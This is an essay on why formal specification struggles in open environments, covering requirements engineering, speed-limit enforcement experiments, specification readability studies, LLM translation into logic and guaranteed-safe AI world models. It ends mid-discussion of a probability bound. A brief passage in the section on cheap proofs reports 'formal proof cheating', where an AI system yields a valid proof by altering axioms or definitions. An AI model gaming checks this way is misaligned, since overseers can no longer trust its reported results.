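# Why formal specification struggles in open environments

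## What a formal specification is and what it takes for granted

A formal specification is a mathematically precise statement of what a machine must output, and when, given the inputs it has received. For example, the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires that no number in the output be larger than the one after it, and that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification.

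Engineers write such statements because a precise statement can be proved. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* divides formal methods into formal specification, the study of how to write unambiguous specifications, and formal verification, the study of how to prove things correct. A proof can cover every input to a program at once. The usual alternative is testing, and *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon, 2026) repeats the standard complaint that tests reach only a tiny fraction of a real system's execution paths.

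A proof about "every input" covers only the inputs that somebody has described. It connects a description of a machine to a description of its surroundings, but it cannot establish that either description is accurate. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued this point in the 1980s.

### The machine and the world around it

The clearest account of what a specification takes for granted comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. It starts from the premise that the people who pay for a machine care about effects farther out in the world, and rarely about what happens at the machine's boundary.

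Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, works through the case of a lift. Passengers want the car to come to the floor where they pressed the button. The control computer does not touch the car. It can set the polarity of the motor, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. A few facts about the lift have to bridge the gap:

- With the polarity set upwards and the motor on, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
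- The car can only move vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it.
- When the motor stops, a rising car travels another 8 inches.

The program starts the motor, waits for the sensor to turn on, and cuts the power. The car then coasts and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear in the machinery lets the car coast for ten inches, the same program will stop it 1.75 inches too high, even though the program has no bugs.

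There are three kinds of statement in this example. The requirement, R, is the condition that people want to hold in the world (the car comes when called). The domain assumptions, D, are what the engineers take to be true of the environment whatever the machine does (the car coasts 8 inches). The specification, S, says how the machine must behave at the boundary (when the sensor flips on, cut the power). Jackson and Pamela Zave set out the relation among the three in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997):

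$$D, S \vdash R$$

The symbol ⊢ reads "entails". If the environment is as D describes it and the machine behaves as S specifies, then R follows by logic alone, so anyone can deduce R from D and S with no further knowledge of lifts. Jackson distinguishes this entailment from the implication "if D and S, then R", which would be one more claim about the environment that somebody would have to check.

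The letters vary by author. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) writes Zave and Jackson's relation as K, S ⊢ R, with K for the domain assumptions, and Jackson's own paper uses E for environment. Verification researchers write much the same idea as E, M ⊨ φ, meaning that a machine M, operating in an environment E, satisfies a property φ. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, uses P for the property, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, use S for the system. This second use of S can confuse anyone who reads both literatures, because S in requirements engineering describes what any acceptable machine must do, whereas the system in verification is a particular machine or a model of one. In both papers, E plays the role of D, and nothing in either formula checks it.

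S must stay at the boundary because a machine cannot respond to an event it cannot sense. Jackson therefore requires that engineers be able to reduce a specification to instructions of two forms: "whenever c is true, cause e within time t" and "whenever c is true, do not permit e." The condition c may refer only to past events that the machine shares with the world, and e must be something the machine controls. Some requirements fail this test. Suppose the lift's owner wants the system to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but no program can meet it with ordinary lift equipment, because the computer cannot detect which passenger pressed which button or which one has left.

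Zave later summed up their paper by saying that in requirements "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". An aircraft is the best example of what this means.

### Reverse thrust on a flooded runway

After touchdown, a jet can redirect its engines' thrust forwards to help it stop. Doing so in the air would be dangerous, so airliners lock the mechanism until the aircraft senses that its wheels are on the ground, as Flight Deck Friend's *Can Planes Reverse?* explains. Jackson based a much-repeated example on a simplified version of this lock. Informally, the requirement is that reverse thrust is available only when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

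The loose English needs tightening first. "Only when" forbids reverse thrust in the air, but it does not oblige the machine to provide reverse thrust on the ground. A lock that never opened would meet it perfectly. What the airline wants is "when, and only when":

R: reverse thrust is available ⇔ the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The computer cannot sense motion along a runway. What it receives is a train of pulses from a sensor on the wheels. (This is a plausible arrangement. Critical Systems Labs' *Nose Gear (NG) Velocity Example* (2011), a fictitious exercise, has a computer estimate an aircraft's ground speed from one pulse per turn of the nose wheel.) The specification can mention only the pulses:

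S: reverse thrust is available ⇔ wheel pulses are arriving.

To get from S to R, the engineers need two assumptions about the world:

D₁: wheel pulses are arriving ⇔ the wheels are turning.

D₂: the wheels are turning ⇔ the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The three together imply R. Thrust is available exactly when pulses arrive, pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. A competent programmer could implement S in a few lines, and a verifier could prove those lines correct.

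Then the aircraft lands on standing water. A tyre that cannot squeeze out the water beneath it lifts and loses some or all of its contact and friction with the runway, an effect the Flight Safety Foundation calls hydroplaning. In Jackson's scenario, the aircraft is moving on the runway but its wheels slide without turning, so D₂ is false. No pulses arrive, so the computer withholds reverse thrust, as S requires, when the wheel brakes have also lost their grip because of the water.

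The program has no bug and the proof has no gap, but D₂, the statement about wheels, was false. D₂ can also fail in the other direction. Wheels may keep spinning for a while after take-off, and a machine that obeyed S would then release the lock in the air. The two errors have very different consequences, but the formula does not distinguish between them.

Writers on software often link this example to a real accident, but the two are less alike than the retellings suggest. On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of them died. On that aircraft the reversers unlocked only when there was weight on both main landing-gear legs. Wheel speed did not affect them, although it was one of the conditions that could release the ground spoilers, the panels on the wing that press a landed aircraft onto its wheels.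 The crew had heard a warning of wind shear and were correcting for a crosswind, so the aircraft touched down on one side first. The reversers were late because they stayed locked until the other leg took weight, not because the wheels were hydroplaning. Accounts of the accident also put pilot error first among its causes.

The Warsaw landing differs from Jackson's example and is arguably a better one. After thinking about flooded runways, a sensible engineer might replace wheel pulses with weight on both legs. That change brings in a new D, that both legs bear weight whenever the aircraft is on the runway, which holds for an ordinary landing but failed for this one.

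### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification expresses what people want. Sutcliffe, in *Requirements Engineering*, borrows the software engineer Barry Boehm's description of verification as "designing the thing right" and validation as "designing the right thing".

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, makes the distinction sharper by splitting each activity in two. Under verification he puts the question whether the program satisfies S, and also the question whether S gives R on the assumption that D holds. Under validation he puts two questions of discovery. Did we find and understand all the relevant requirements? Did we find and understand all the relevant domain properties? (Usage is not uniform. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*,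 teach D, S ⊢ R to their students under the name "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", although Easterbrook files that deduction under verification.)

These questions differ in kind. Given a precise S, whether a program satisfies it is an objective matter, and Easterbrook thinks a computer could conceivably settle it. But nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts about runways to check D against, so people who know runways have to look at D and notice what is missing. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, finds that validation depends heavily on such knowledge.

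Easterbrook gives the example of a password-protected door that should admit only authorised staff. The computer cannot detect who is authorised, so the specification S is to unlock the door when someone types a valid password, and D is the assumption that staff remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. This may work well in an office, but in a care home where residents forget and share their passwords, the same program lets in unauthorised people. It still passes verification, since neither S nor the code has changed.

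A similar but much graver confusion contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A lamp on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The lamp was supposed to show "shut" if and only if the valve was shut, but Jackson reports that it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson blames this substitution on the lack of any explicit statement of what "valve shut" referred to.

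Jackson writes in a later essay, *Engineering and Software Engineering*, that there is good reason to think most failures in developing critical systems have causes other than a program's failure to satisfy its formal specification. This is an experienced engineer's judgement, not a count of failures. If he is right, verification alone addresses the smaller part of the problem.

Defenders of formal methods reasonably reply that every engineering method rests on assumptions about the world, and that formal methods at least make people write them down. An engineer who has written down D₂ can show it to a pilot, and Easterbrook recommends recording domain properties for this reason. Wing observes that attempting verification may also force changes to the description of the environment or to the property. But the pilot still has to think of the flood to see that D₂ can be false.

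### What makes a system easy to specify

D is a small worry for closed systems, meaning those whose relevant inputs, states and surroundings engineers can list or bound in advance. Seshia and colleagues give the example of device drivers, the small programs through which an operating system controls hardware. The interface between a driver and its environment is well defined, and a verifier who does not know exactly what the environment will do can model it as able to do more than it really can. A driver that is safe against this larger set of behaviours is also safe against the real ones. This method is not available for an open environment, where nobody can list the relevant objects, events and actors in advance.

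Being closed is not sufficient, however, and the best evidence for this comes from someone who sells formal verification. Dodds (2024), in *Proofs in the Wild*, introduces himself as a principal scientist at Galois, a contract research company, with proofs about parsers, cryptography and protocols behind him. His essay on the company's site, Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, lists five features that the most useful formal specifications tend to have:

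- They are mathematically clean, so that a fairly simple set of mathematical notions is enough to write them.
- They are easy to reason about, and a person or a tool can use them to understand the system.
- They are encapsulated: the system has a clear inside and outside, and the specification describes what happens at the boundary.
- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them.
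- They are stable under change, so that small alterations to the system leave them mostly alone.

A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, fits all five. Its input is text and its output is machine code. Everyone agrees that the output should do what the source code says, and this requirement will stay the same when next year's version has better optimisations. A microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system, fits too, since it deals with other programs through a small set of defined operations. Compilers and microkernels are also among the successes of formal verification, and Dodds does not think this is a coincidence. Even here D is not empty. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* points out that CompCert, a verified compiler, probably runs on an unverified operating system and an unverified processor. But unlike a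 runway, the processor was built to behave as its manual describes.

Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format on SafeDocs, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. It worked closely with the PDF Association and used a language it had built for the purpose. By Dodds's own account, the resulting specification neither describes what real PDF readers do nor lays down what they should do. Yet PDF seems well suited to formal specification, since it has a maintained standard, a huge stock of examples and many working implementations, and doesn't depend on physical conditions such as the weather.

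When a file will not open, people blame the reader rather than the program that made the file, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files. Each does so slightly differently, and two readers may therefore interpret the same faulty file differently. In a large collection, some files are known to be good and some are known to be malicious, but Dodds says nobody can tell which the majority are.

Dodds concludes from this and from his dealings with clients that, outside a few domains, specifications have not been written, and that there is reason to believe nobody can write a precise and coherent one. The PDF case supports a slightly weaker claim. Someone could precisely specify a strict subset of PDF and verify a reader for it, but that reader would reject many of the files people receive. Galois failed to find a specification that was both precise and acceptable to the people who use the format.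 Dodds acknowledges that today's easy cases are easy only because of fifty years of work on specification tools, so the boundary of what can be specified may shift. But he does not expect easier proofs to shift it, and predicts that if AI makes proofs abundant, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

### Which term gives way

The formula D, S ⊢ R helps diagnose the problems of specification in open environments because different problems affect different terms.

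R may misstate the goal. One example is the aircraft lock that never opens and so satisfies "only when". Another is the word "runway", since wheels also turn on taxiways. SKYbrary's *Thrust Reversers*, a guide for flight crews, advises that low-wing aircraft with engines under the wings use reverse thrust only on an active runway, because the engines can suck in debris elsewhere. If R literally means "runway", D₂ is false every time the aircraft taxis to its gate. If R means "on the ground", its author used the wrong word. A proof would succeed on either reading, so somebody has to decide which one the airline wants.

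D may be incomplete. Jackson notes that engineers designed the keyboard circuit to leave no doubt whether someone hit a particular key, but there may be real doubt whether one car hit another. It is reasonable to demand that S be formal, because it describes keys and sensors. D has to describe things like cars and water, and Jackson concedes that any general statement about them may have unlimited exceptions.

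D may also be true when the engineers write it and false later. Jackson wants D to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, which makes D a forecast. He says a new system changes traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are very hard to predict. An accurate description of last year's traffic could therefore be wrong once the system is in use.

The requirements, R, may also change. Easterbrook remarks that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things she would like it to do. Dodds reports telling clients that their system departs from its specification, only to hear that they had changed that six months earlier. Some teams respond by freezing the requirements at the start of a project. This gives them a fixed target to verify against, but Easterbrook says they risk delivering a product that is useless by the time it is finished.

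## The distance between an abstract goal and a checkable specification

A lift passenger wants the car to come, and an engineer can turn that wish into a rule about sensors and motors in a few steps. Many other goals take many more steps, or much harder ones, to turn into something a machine can check. The goal-specification distance is the number and difficulty of these interpretive steps. At each step someone settles a question that the goal left open, and a proof about the finished specification cannot show whether they settled it well.

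### From peace to four volts

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, described a very long chain of such steps. The people want peace. The President thinks peace requires a strong defence, and the Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. The weapons designers ask for control systems to monitor radar signals, so the computer companies are asked for a system that responds to six particular radar patterns. Their engineers build amplifiers with certain circuit characteristics. At the end of the chain, a technician must write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on one incoming wire.

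The technician's program is short and precise, and somebody could prove it correct. But Smith asks whose intention counts if a correct program is one that does what people intended. It might be the technician's, or it might be what we would say twenty years later that somebody should have intended.

Verification proves that a program is correct relative to a specification S, and S here is about volts. This is fine as long as nobody takes the proof to mean more. But a President who learns that the early-warning software is "proven correct" will probably think the claim is about missiles. Smith thought the word "correct" so misleading that he wanted the field to stop calling its work verification.

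Most objections to the chain will be to steps far above the technician. A pacifist would reject the step from peace to a strong defence, and a radar specialist might reject the choice of six patterns. Both could be right without making the proof invalid.

Smith also explains why designers tend to specify systems at a low level. An early-warning system includes its operators, and nobody can prove much about what people will do. Designers can avoid this problem by specifying the machine relative to its operators' actions, but that pushes them towards describing the machine's internal behaviour. They end up proving that the system will raise a certain line by 3 volts, when they wanted to know that it will launch a missile only if the attack is real.

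Parts of Smith's paper are out of date. He wrote that verifiers could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, and people have since verified whole compilers and microkernels. But being able to verify longer programs doesn't help the technician turn the goal of peace into a checkable specification.

### Splitting a goal into subgoals

Requirements engineers have a more disciplined way down from a goal. The Belgian computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde and his colleagues developed one widely taught method, KAOS, from the early 1990s. An engineer using KAOS takes a goal and asks how people and machines could achieve it. The answers are subgoals, which the engineer splits in turn. For a goal G with subgoals G₁ to Gₙ, the split is complete if

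$$D, G_1, \dots, G_n \vdash G$$

This applies the formula D, S ⊢ R at every level of the tree. KAOS also requires that no subgoal be superfluous and that the subgoals not contradict D or one another, because contradictory statements entail everything, including G.

The splitting stops when each remaining subgoal could be the responsibility of a single agent (a program, a device or a person). The program's subgoals make up S. The rest go into D, because an engineer can expect drivers or sensors to behave a certain way but cannot program them to.

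Suppose a highway authority wants drivers to keep to a limit of 55 miles an hour. An engineer might split the goal like this:

- A sensor accurately records the speed of every car.
- A program issues a ticket whenever the record shows a car speeding.
- If speeding reliably brings a ticket, drivers keep to the limit.

Only the second subgoal is a job for the programmer. The third is a guess about human behaviour. (A goal that nobody thought of never enters the tree at all.)

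Smith's chain does badly on this test because "The country has a strong defence" entails "there is peace" only with a further assumption, perhaps that nobody attacks a well-defended country and that such a country attacks nobody. Engineers using KAOS would have to write that assumption into D, where its weakness is plain. They would still have to decide whether to accept it or to prefer another split that begins with a disarmament treaty. Van Lamsweerde classes goals like peace separately as "soft goals", which have no clear-cut test of success and which engineers use mainly to compare designs, so strict entailment starts only some way down the tree.

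Some goals are unachievable. The responsible agent may be unable to sense what the goal mentions, as when the lift computer could not tell its passengers apart. Or a condition may exist that would make the goal fail, which KAOS calls an obstacle. The engineer can then give the goal to a different agent, add a subgoal that prevents the obstacle, or weaken the goal until an agent can achieve it.

The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* discusses an experiment in which hilly roads pushed a car over the speed limit even though the driver had set the cruise control to exactly that speed. An engineer might therefore weaken "no car exceeds 55" to "no car exceeds 55 by more than x miles an hour for longer than t seconds". A careful driver can comply with this, but somebody has to choose x and t, and the speed limit doesn't specify either. Operators of red-light cameras have had to make a similar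 choice. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) report in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that the cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

Researchers have started using large language models (LLMs) to split goals into conditions. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with a driving goal in English, such as "respond correctly to a sudden obstacle on the road". The model lists conditions that could bring the goal about (for example, that the driver applies emergency braking), merges those that overlap, and translates them into logic. The pipeline also looks for the smallest sets of conditions sufficient for the goal, and it found such sets in two driving scenarios.

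The sufficiency test is much looser than the one in KAOS. Rehan and colleagues run it on the English versions of the conditions because they find that language models reason better in English. A separate engine checks the logical versions for syntax, consistency with existing rules, and compatibility with certain safety properties. Only the model's translation connects the English sentences judged sufficient for the goal to the formulas that are formally checked. The model explains each translation, and a person can inspect the explanation. The model also has to interpret "correctly", and emergency braking may not be correct when a lorry is close behind.

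### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Peace is an extreme case. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether the gap closes when the goal is already a number. They had 52 programmers, working separately, automate the enforcement of a speed limit. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy. They had two weeks, a file of speed limits, and real speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius.

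The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the limit was 55 miles an hour, and that over a 66-minute drive the driver rarely exceeded it and never by more than 10. A group told to implement the "letter of the law" issued 498 tickets, or one every eight seconds, while a group told to implement the "intent of the law" issued one.

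It's easy to see how this happens with a few made-up readings, taken one second apart:

54, 56, 57, 54, 56, 54

A program that tickets every reading above 55 issues three tickets. If it counts consecutive readings above the limit as one offence, it issues two. If the programmer also decides that dropping to 54 for one second doesn't end an offence, it issues one. If the programmer allows the tolerance of 5 to 10 miles an hour that Ars Technica says most police officers allow, it issues none. All four programs could be free of bugs. The programmers disagreed about what counts as one offence, which a speed limit does not define. Police officers with speed guns seldom had to decide this, because they did not have a reading for every second of the drive.

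The contrast between 498 tickets and one is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the difference came from the experimenters, who gave the two groups different instructions, and Beyer does not say whether the figures are averages. The students also had no legal training. The range across all 52 programs, from no tickets to one per reading, is better evidence that competent people can interpret the same simple rule very differently.

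A further group received a spoken briefing and a carefully written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed for accuracy. Shay and her colleagues report that this reduced the differences between the programs but did not eliminate them. Even if all the programs had produced the same results, that would have shown only that the specification was clear. Whoever drafted it would still have decided what counts as one offence. That may well be better than having 52 students decide, since two people with relevant training had reviewed the specification.

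Smith's question about whose intention counts has practical consequences when law is translated into code. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) warns that such translation lets software developers build their own interpretation of the law into their programs. It also describes an extreme answer to Smith's question, the doctrine among users of the Ethereum blockchain that "code is law", which treats even behaviour nobody expected as a feature of the code and not an error. The doctrine lost support after an attacker exploited a program called TheDAO. People evidently did have an intention apart from the code, and they noticed this when the program violated that intention.

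The West Point students had a similar experience. Beyer reports that when the experimenters asked the students if they would want their own systems to monitor their driving, they overwhelmingly said no.

### Checking the result against the intention

People could check the many choices made during refinement by reading the finished specification, but only if they can tell whether it is what they meant. Researchers have often claimed that formal specifications are easy to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

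They then ran a test with signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating how quantities may change over time. In STL, G[a,b] p means that p holds at every moment from time a to time b, and F[a,b] p means that p holds at some moment in that period. To take a simpler example than theirs, imagine a game of capture the flag in which the blue player, starting at home, has 20 seconds to fetch the flag and bring it home without touching a red player. Somebody writes:

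$$F_{[0,20]}(\text{at flag}) \land F_{[0,20]}(\text{at home}) \land G_{[0,20]}(\text{not touching red})$$

Every winning plan satisfies this formula. A plan in which blue walks to the flag and stays there also satisfies it, because blue was at home at time 0 and the formula does not require the visit home to come after the visit to the flag.

The experiment used a game of this kind on a grid. Each of 62 adults saw 30 specifications and decided, for each one, whether every plan that met it would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because some plans that met it would lose. The specifications were 17 to 49 symbols long, and the red players never moved. Participants earned more for correct answers.

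Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop once they find it. Someone who did this with the formula above would approve it.

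Unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation. Presenting the specifications as indented English text or as decision trees produced no detectable improvement over raw formulas, although participants preferred the English.

Thirteen of the 62 participants were familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated with somewhat higher scores (0.28). But these thirteen were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants were less confident when they were wrong, but only by a negligible amount.

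The 45% figure does not measure the success rate of a professional review. The task was new to every participant, only a few dollars were at stake, and experts in formal methods do not normally check specifications by eye. Siu and colleagues say they do not tie the figure to real-world performance. Participants approved faulty specifications more readily than they rejected sound ones, and I expect that tendency to carry over better than the percentage.

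Two earlier lines of research support this. Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed data from a study by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers trained in a related logic judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Vinter also found it among computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When a Z specification mentioned real-world things, they used everyday reasoning about those things and stopped following the formula.

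*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for writing legislation as code. The researchers gave French lawyers a two-hour course, showed them code with a planted bug, and asked whether they could certify that it did exactly what the law says and nothing more. In the second round, seven said yes, and two of those seven spotted the bug. *Catala* calls the result very encouraging. It is encouraging about lawyers' ability to learn to follow the code, especially as the law seems to have been the unfamiliar American tax code. But it is worrying about certification, because the other five were willing to certify a program with a mistake in it.

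### Translating language into logic

Engineers usually collect requirements in ordinary language and translate them into logic by hand. Siu and colleagues report that participants in Greenman's study made many mistakes translating English into logic but tended to do well translating logic into English. Language models can now do the translation, but they still need accurate human supervision, according to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025).

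Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in LLM agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. They call specification the bottleneck. When language models translate English into a formal language, the output is generally well-formed but often has the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, had the correct meaning.

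Software can catch errors in a formula's form but not in its meaning. Dantas and colleagues use the example rule that authentication must precede data access. Suppose a model translates it as "the user authenticates at some time, and the user accesses the data at some time", which repeats the mistake in the capture-the-flag formula. A parser will accept this translation, and a verifier may then prove that an agent satisfies it even though the agent reads the data before authenticating.

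The benchmark figure deserves caution. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine principal claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, and they expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. Their review also covers publications from 2022 to 2026, when language models improved enormously, so the newest models may translate much better. Whatever the percentage, a fluent, well-formed formula is poor evidence that the translation is right.

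### When proofs become cheap

Dodds predicts that engineers with abundant AI proofs will soon run out of systems they know how to specify, because AI proving speeds up only one part of the work. To use D, S ⊢ R, people have to decide on R, write S, examine D, and prove the entailment. If a machine can do the proving in minutes, the other three jobs still take as long as before and become nearly all of the work. There will also be more of these jobs, since teams for which proofs were always impractical will now want specifications to prove things about.

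Automating proofs may also remove an unplanned check on the specification. Someone who spends months on a proof has to read every clause of the specification and think about why it is there. An automatic prover could confirm that blue's plan satisfies the faulty flag formula without anyone having thought about the trip home.

A valid proof can also be meaningless, as when D contradicts itself and so entails every property. Rehan and colleagues describe "formal proof cheating", in which an AI system produces a technically valid proof by altering the axioms or definitions. Anyone who receives a machine's proof therefore has to check what the machine proved, even if the proof is undoubtedly valid.

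Automation can help with some of this. A solver can test whether D is consistent and whether any plan satisfies S. Better language models should also make fewer mistakes about what English sentences mean. But if the highway authority had never chosen x and t for the speed limit, even a perfect translator would have to guess them or ask.

### Finding mistakes by writing things down

Defenders of formal methods can accept most of this and still argue that specification is worthwhile, because writing a specification exposes errors even if nobody finishes it. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* credits encoding law with revealing inconsistencies in regulations and reducing their ambiguity. In France, researchers have been working with the tax authority to modernise the program that calculates what each taxpayer owes under about 3,500 pages of tax code. They worked out a precise meaning for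 the authority's own programming language, which dates from 1990, and designed a cleaner successor. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that, even without any proofs, expressing tax law this way gives people new ways to understand and debate it.

Writing a rule precisely can expose mistakes, but not all of them, because an exact rule can still have consequences that its author never worked out. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines European traffic regulations whose numerical rules have undesirable consequences, and finds that some of the problems could have escaped notice even if the law had been written as pseudocode.

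People often notice such consequences once they see a case. Some of the students in the speed-limit experiment discovered from the output that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. A solver or a language model could produce such cases on purpose. Given the flag formula, it could search for plans that satisfy every clause and show one in which blue stands at the flag until time runs out. A person who would have approved the formula can see at once that blue has not won. If the plan is unacceptable, the engineer corrects the formula and the machine searches again.

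Siu and colleagues recommend a similar approach, showing people example executions beside a specification. They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, to counter the habit of saying yes to whichever one is in front of them. They have not tested either proposal. Greenman's data provide a little indirect support, because people judging single sequences of events did better than Siu's participants, who had to consider all possible plans. But Greenman's participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from, so the comparison is rough.

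Somebody still has to judge the examples, and for the speed limit that person would again have to decide what counts as one offence. The machine can also draw examples only from its world model, the mathematical description it has of the environment. The red players in Siu's game never move, so a search through that game's possible plans would never find one in which a red player walks over and catches blue.

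## Modelling an environment that cannot be listed in advance

Designers of real systems face the same limit as the search through Siu's game, because every model leaves out most of the world.

Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the warning. The system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The cause was the moon, which had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth. The designers had not predicted this.

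Nobody had formally specified the Thule system, but Smith claims that doing so would have made no difference. The designers could have written a specification and proved that the program met it, but there is no reason to think they would have considered the moon.

### Program, model and world

Smith distinguishes two relations and says the word "correct" is used for both. The first is between a program and a model, the designers' simplified description of the world, and the second is between that model and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions and programs correspond to models, and program verification grew out of it. Smith says there is no theory of how models correspond to the world, and little agreement about what one would look like. He prefers to say that a proof establishes "relative consistency", because the program and the specification are both written in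 terms of the same model.

The entailment D, S ⊢ R concerns the relation between the program and the model, so proving it does not show that D is true, which depends on whether the model matches the world.

Models have to leave things out to be usable. A model for calculating drug doses includes the patient's weight and omits their taste in music. Sometimes an omission matters, as with the traffic lights Smith describes, which detect cars by their metal and so miss bicycles. He also once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got a green light, because the tractor was slower than the system's model allowed for.

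A designer can add tractors to the model after seeing one get stuck. Adding everything that matters beforehand is much harder, as Smith shows with a refrigerator. Suppose a contract requires the refrigerator to keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees. One customer puts a running toaster inside and complains that the interior is too warm. Another turns the refrigerator upside down, spins it at 10,000 revolutions a minute, or unplugs it. The manufacturer would blame the customer in each case, so the contract needs a description of proper use. But that description has to cover everything people might do to a refrigerator, and the list has no obvious end.

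Simulation does not solve this problem, because a simulator is itself built from a model. Smith says it therefore tests only the relation between program and model. If the designers at Thule had written a simulator, it would presumably not have included the moon, and the system would have passed its tests.

Smith's claim that there is no theory of how models relate to the world is a little strong. Statisticians have good methods for testing a model against the world by comparing its predictions with observations. However, these methods require observations of the relevant conditions, and nobody had observed that radar under a rising moon until it gave the alarm.

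### The guaranteed safe approach

The most ambitious attempt to bring the environment inside the proof comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their paper describes a family of research programmes with three components in common:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which says mathematically which effects are acceptable;
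- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Despite its name, a "safety specification" corresponds to R rather than S, because it concerns outcomes in the world, such as whether a person comes to harm. The world model plays the role of D. As Dalrymple and colleagues rightly point out, a verifier without a world model can check only which outputs follow from which inputs, and people usually care about the effects of those outputs.

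Under their definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, "conservatively overapproximate" them. Verifiers use the same method to model the surroundings of a device driver, allowing more behaviour than can really occur. The method works only if the model's behaviours include all the real ones.

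Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: the model is a trained simulator that nobody can look inside.
- Level 2: a machine learns to generate causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
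- Level 3: the model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models, which a machine may have helped to write and which human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: a proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A single system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might treat the sensors at Level 5 while using much weaker models for social life.

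At Level 3, an expert auditing the Thule radar model might have asked about the moon, but might also have confirmed that every line was true without noticing that the moon was missing. Even Level 4 would not have been enough by itself, because the laws of physics permit the moon to reflect radar but do not imply that there is a moon. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about chemistry. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells, which must come from observation because nobody can deduce them from physics alone.

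People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and they note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose a nondeterministic model instead. It defines a set of possible behaviours for each person without predicting which one the person will choose, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. For example, a model of a pedestrian might only limit her speed to 3 metres a second in any direction. The proof would then hold whatever her reason for crossing the road, and even if she changed her mind halfway, but not if she ran faster than that limit.

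### What the bound needs

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. Part of their answer is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. They illustrate this in a footnote. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved that the system meets its specification for n steps relative to the model. Then the probability that the system meets the specification in the real world is at least

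$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

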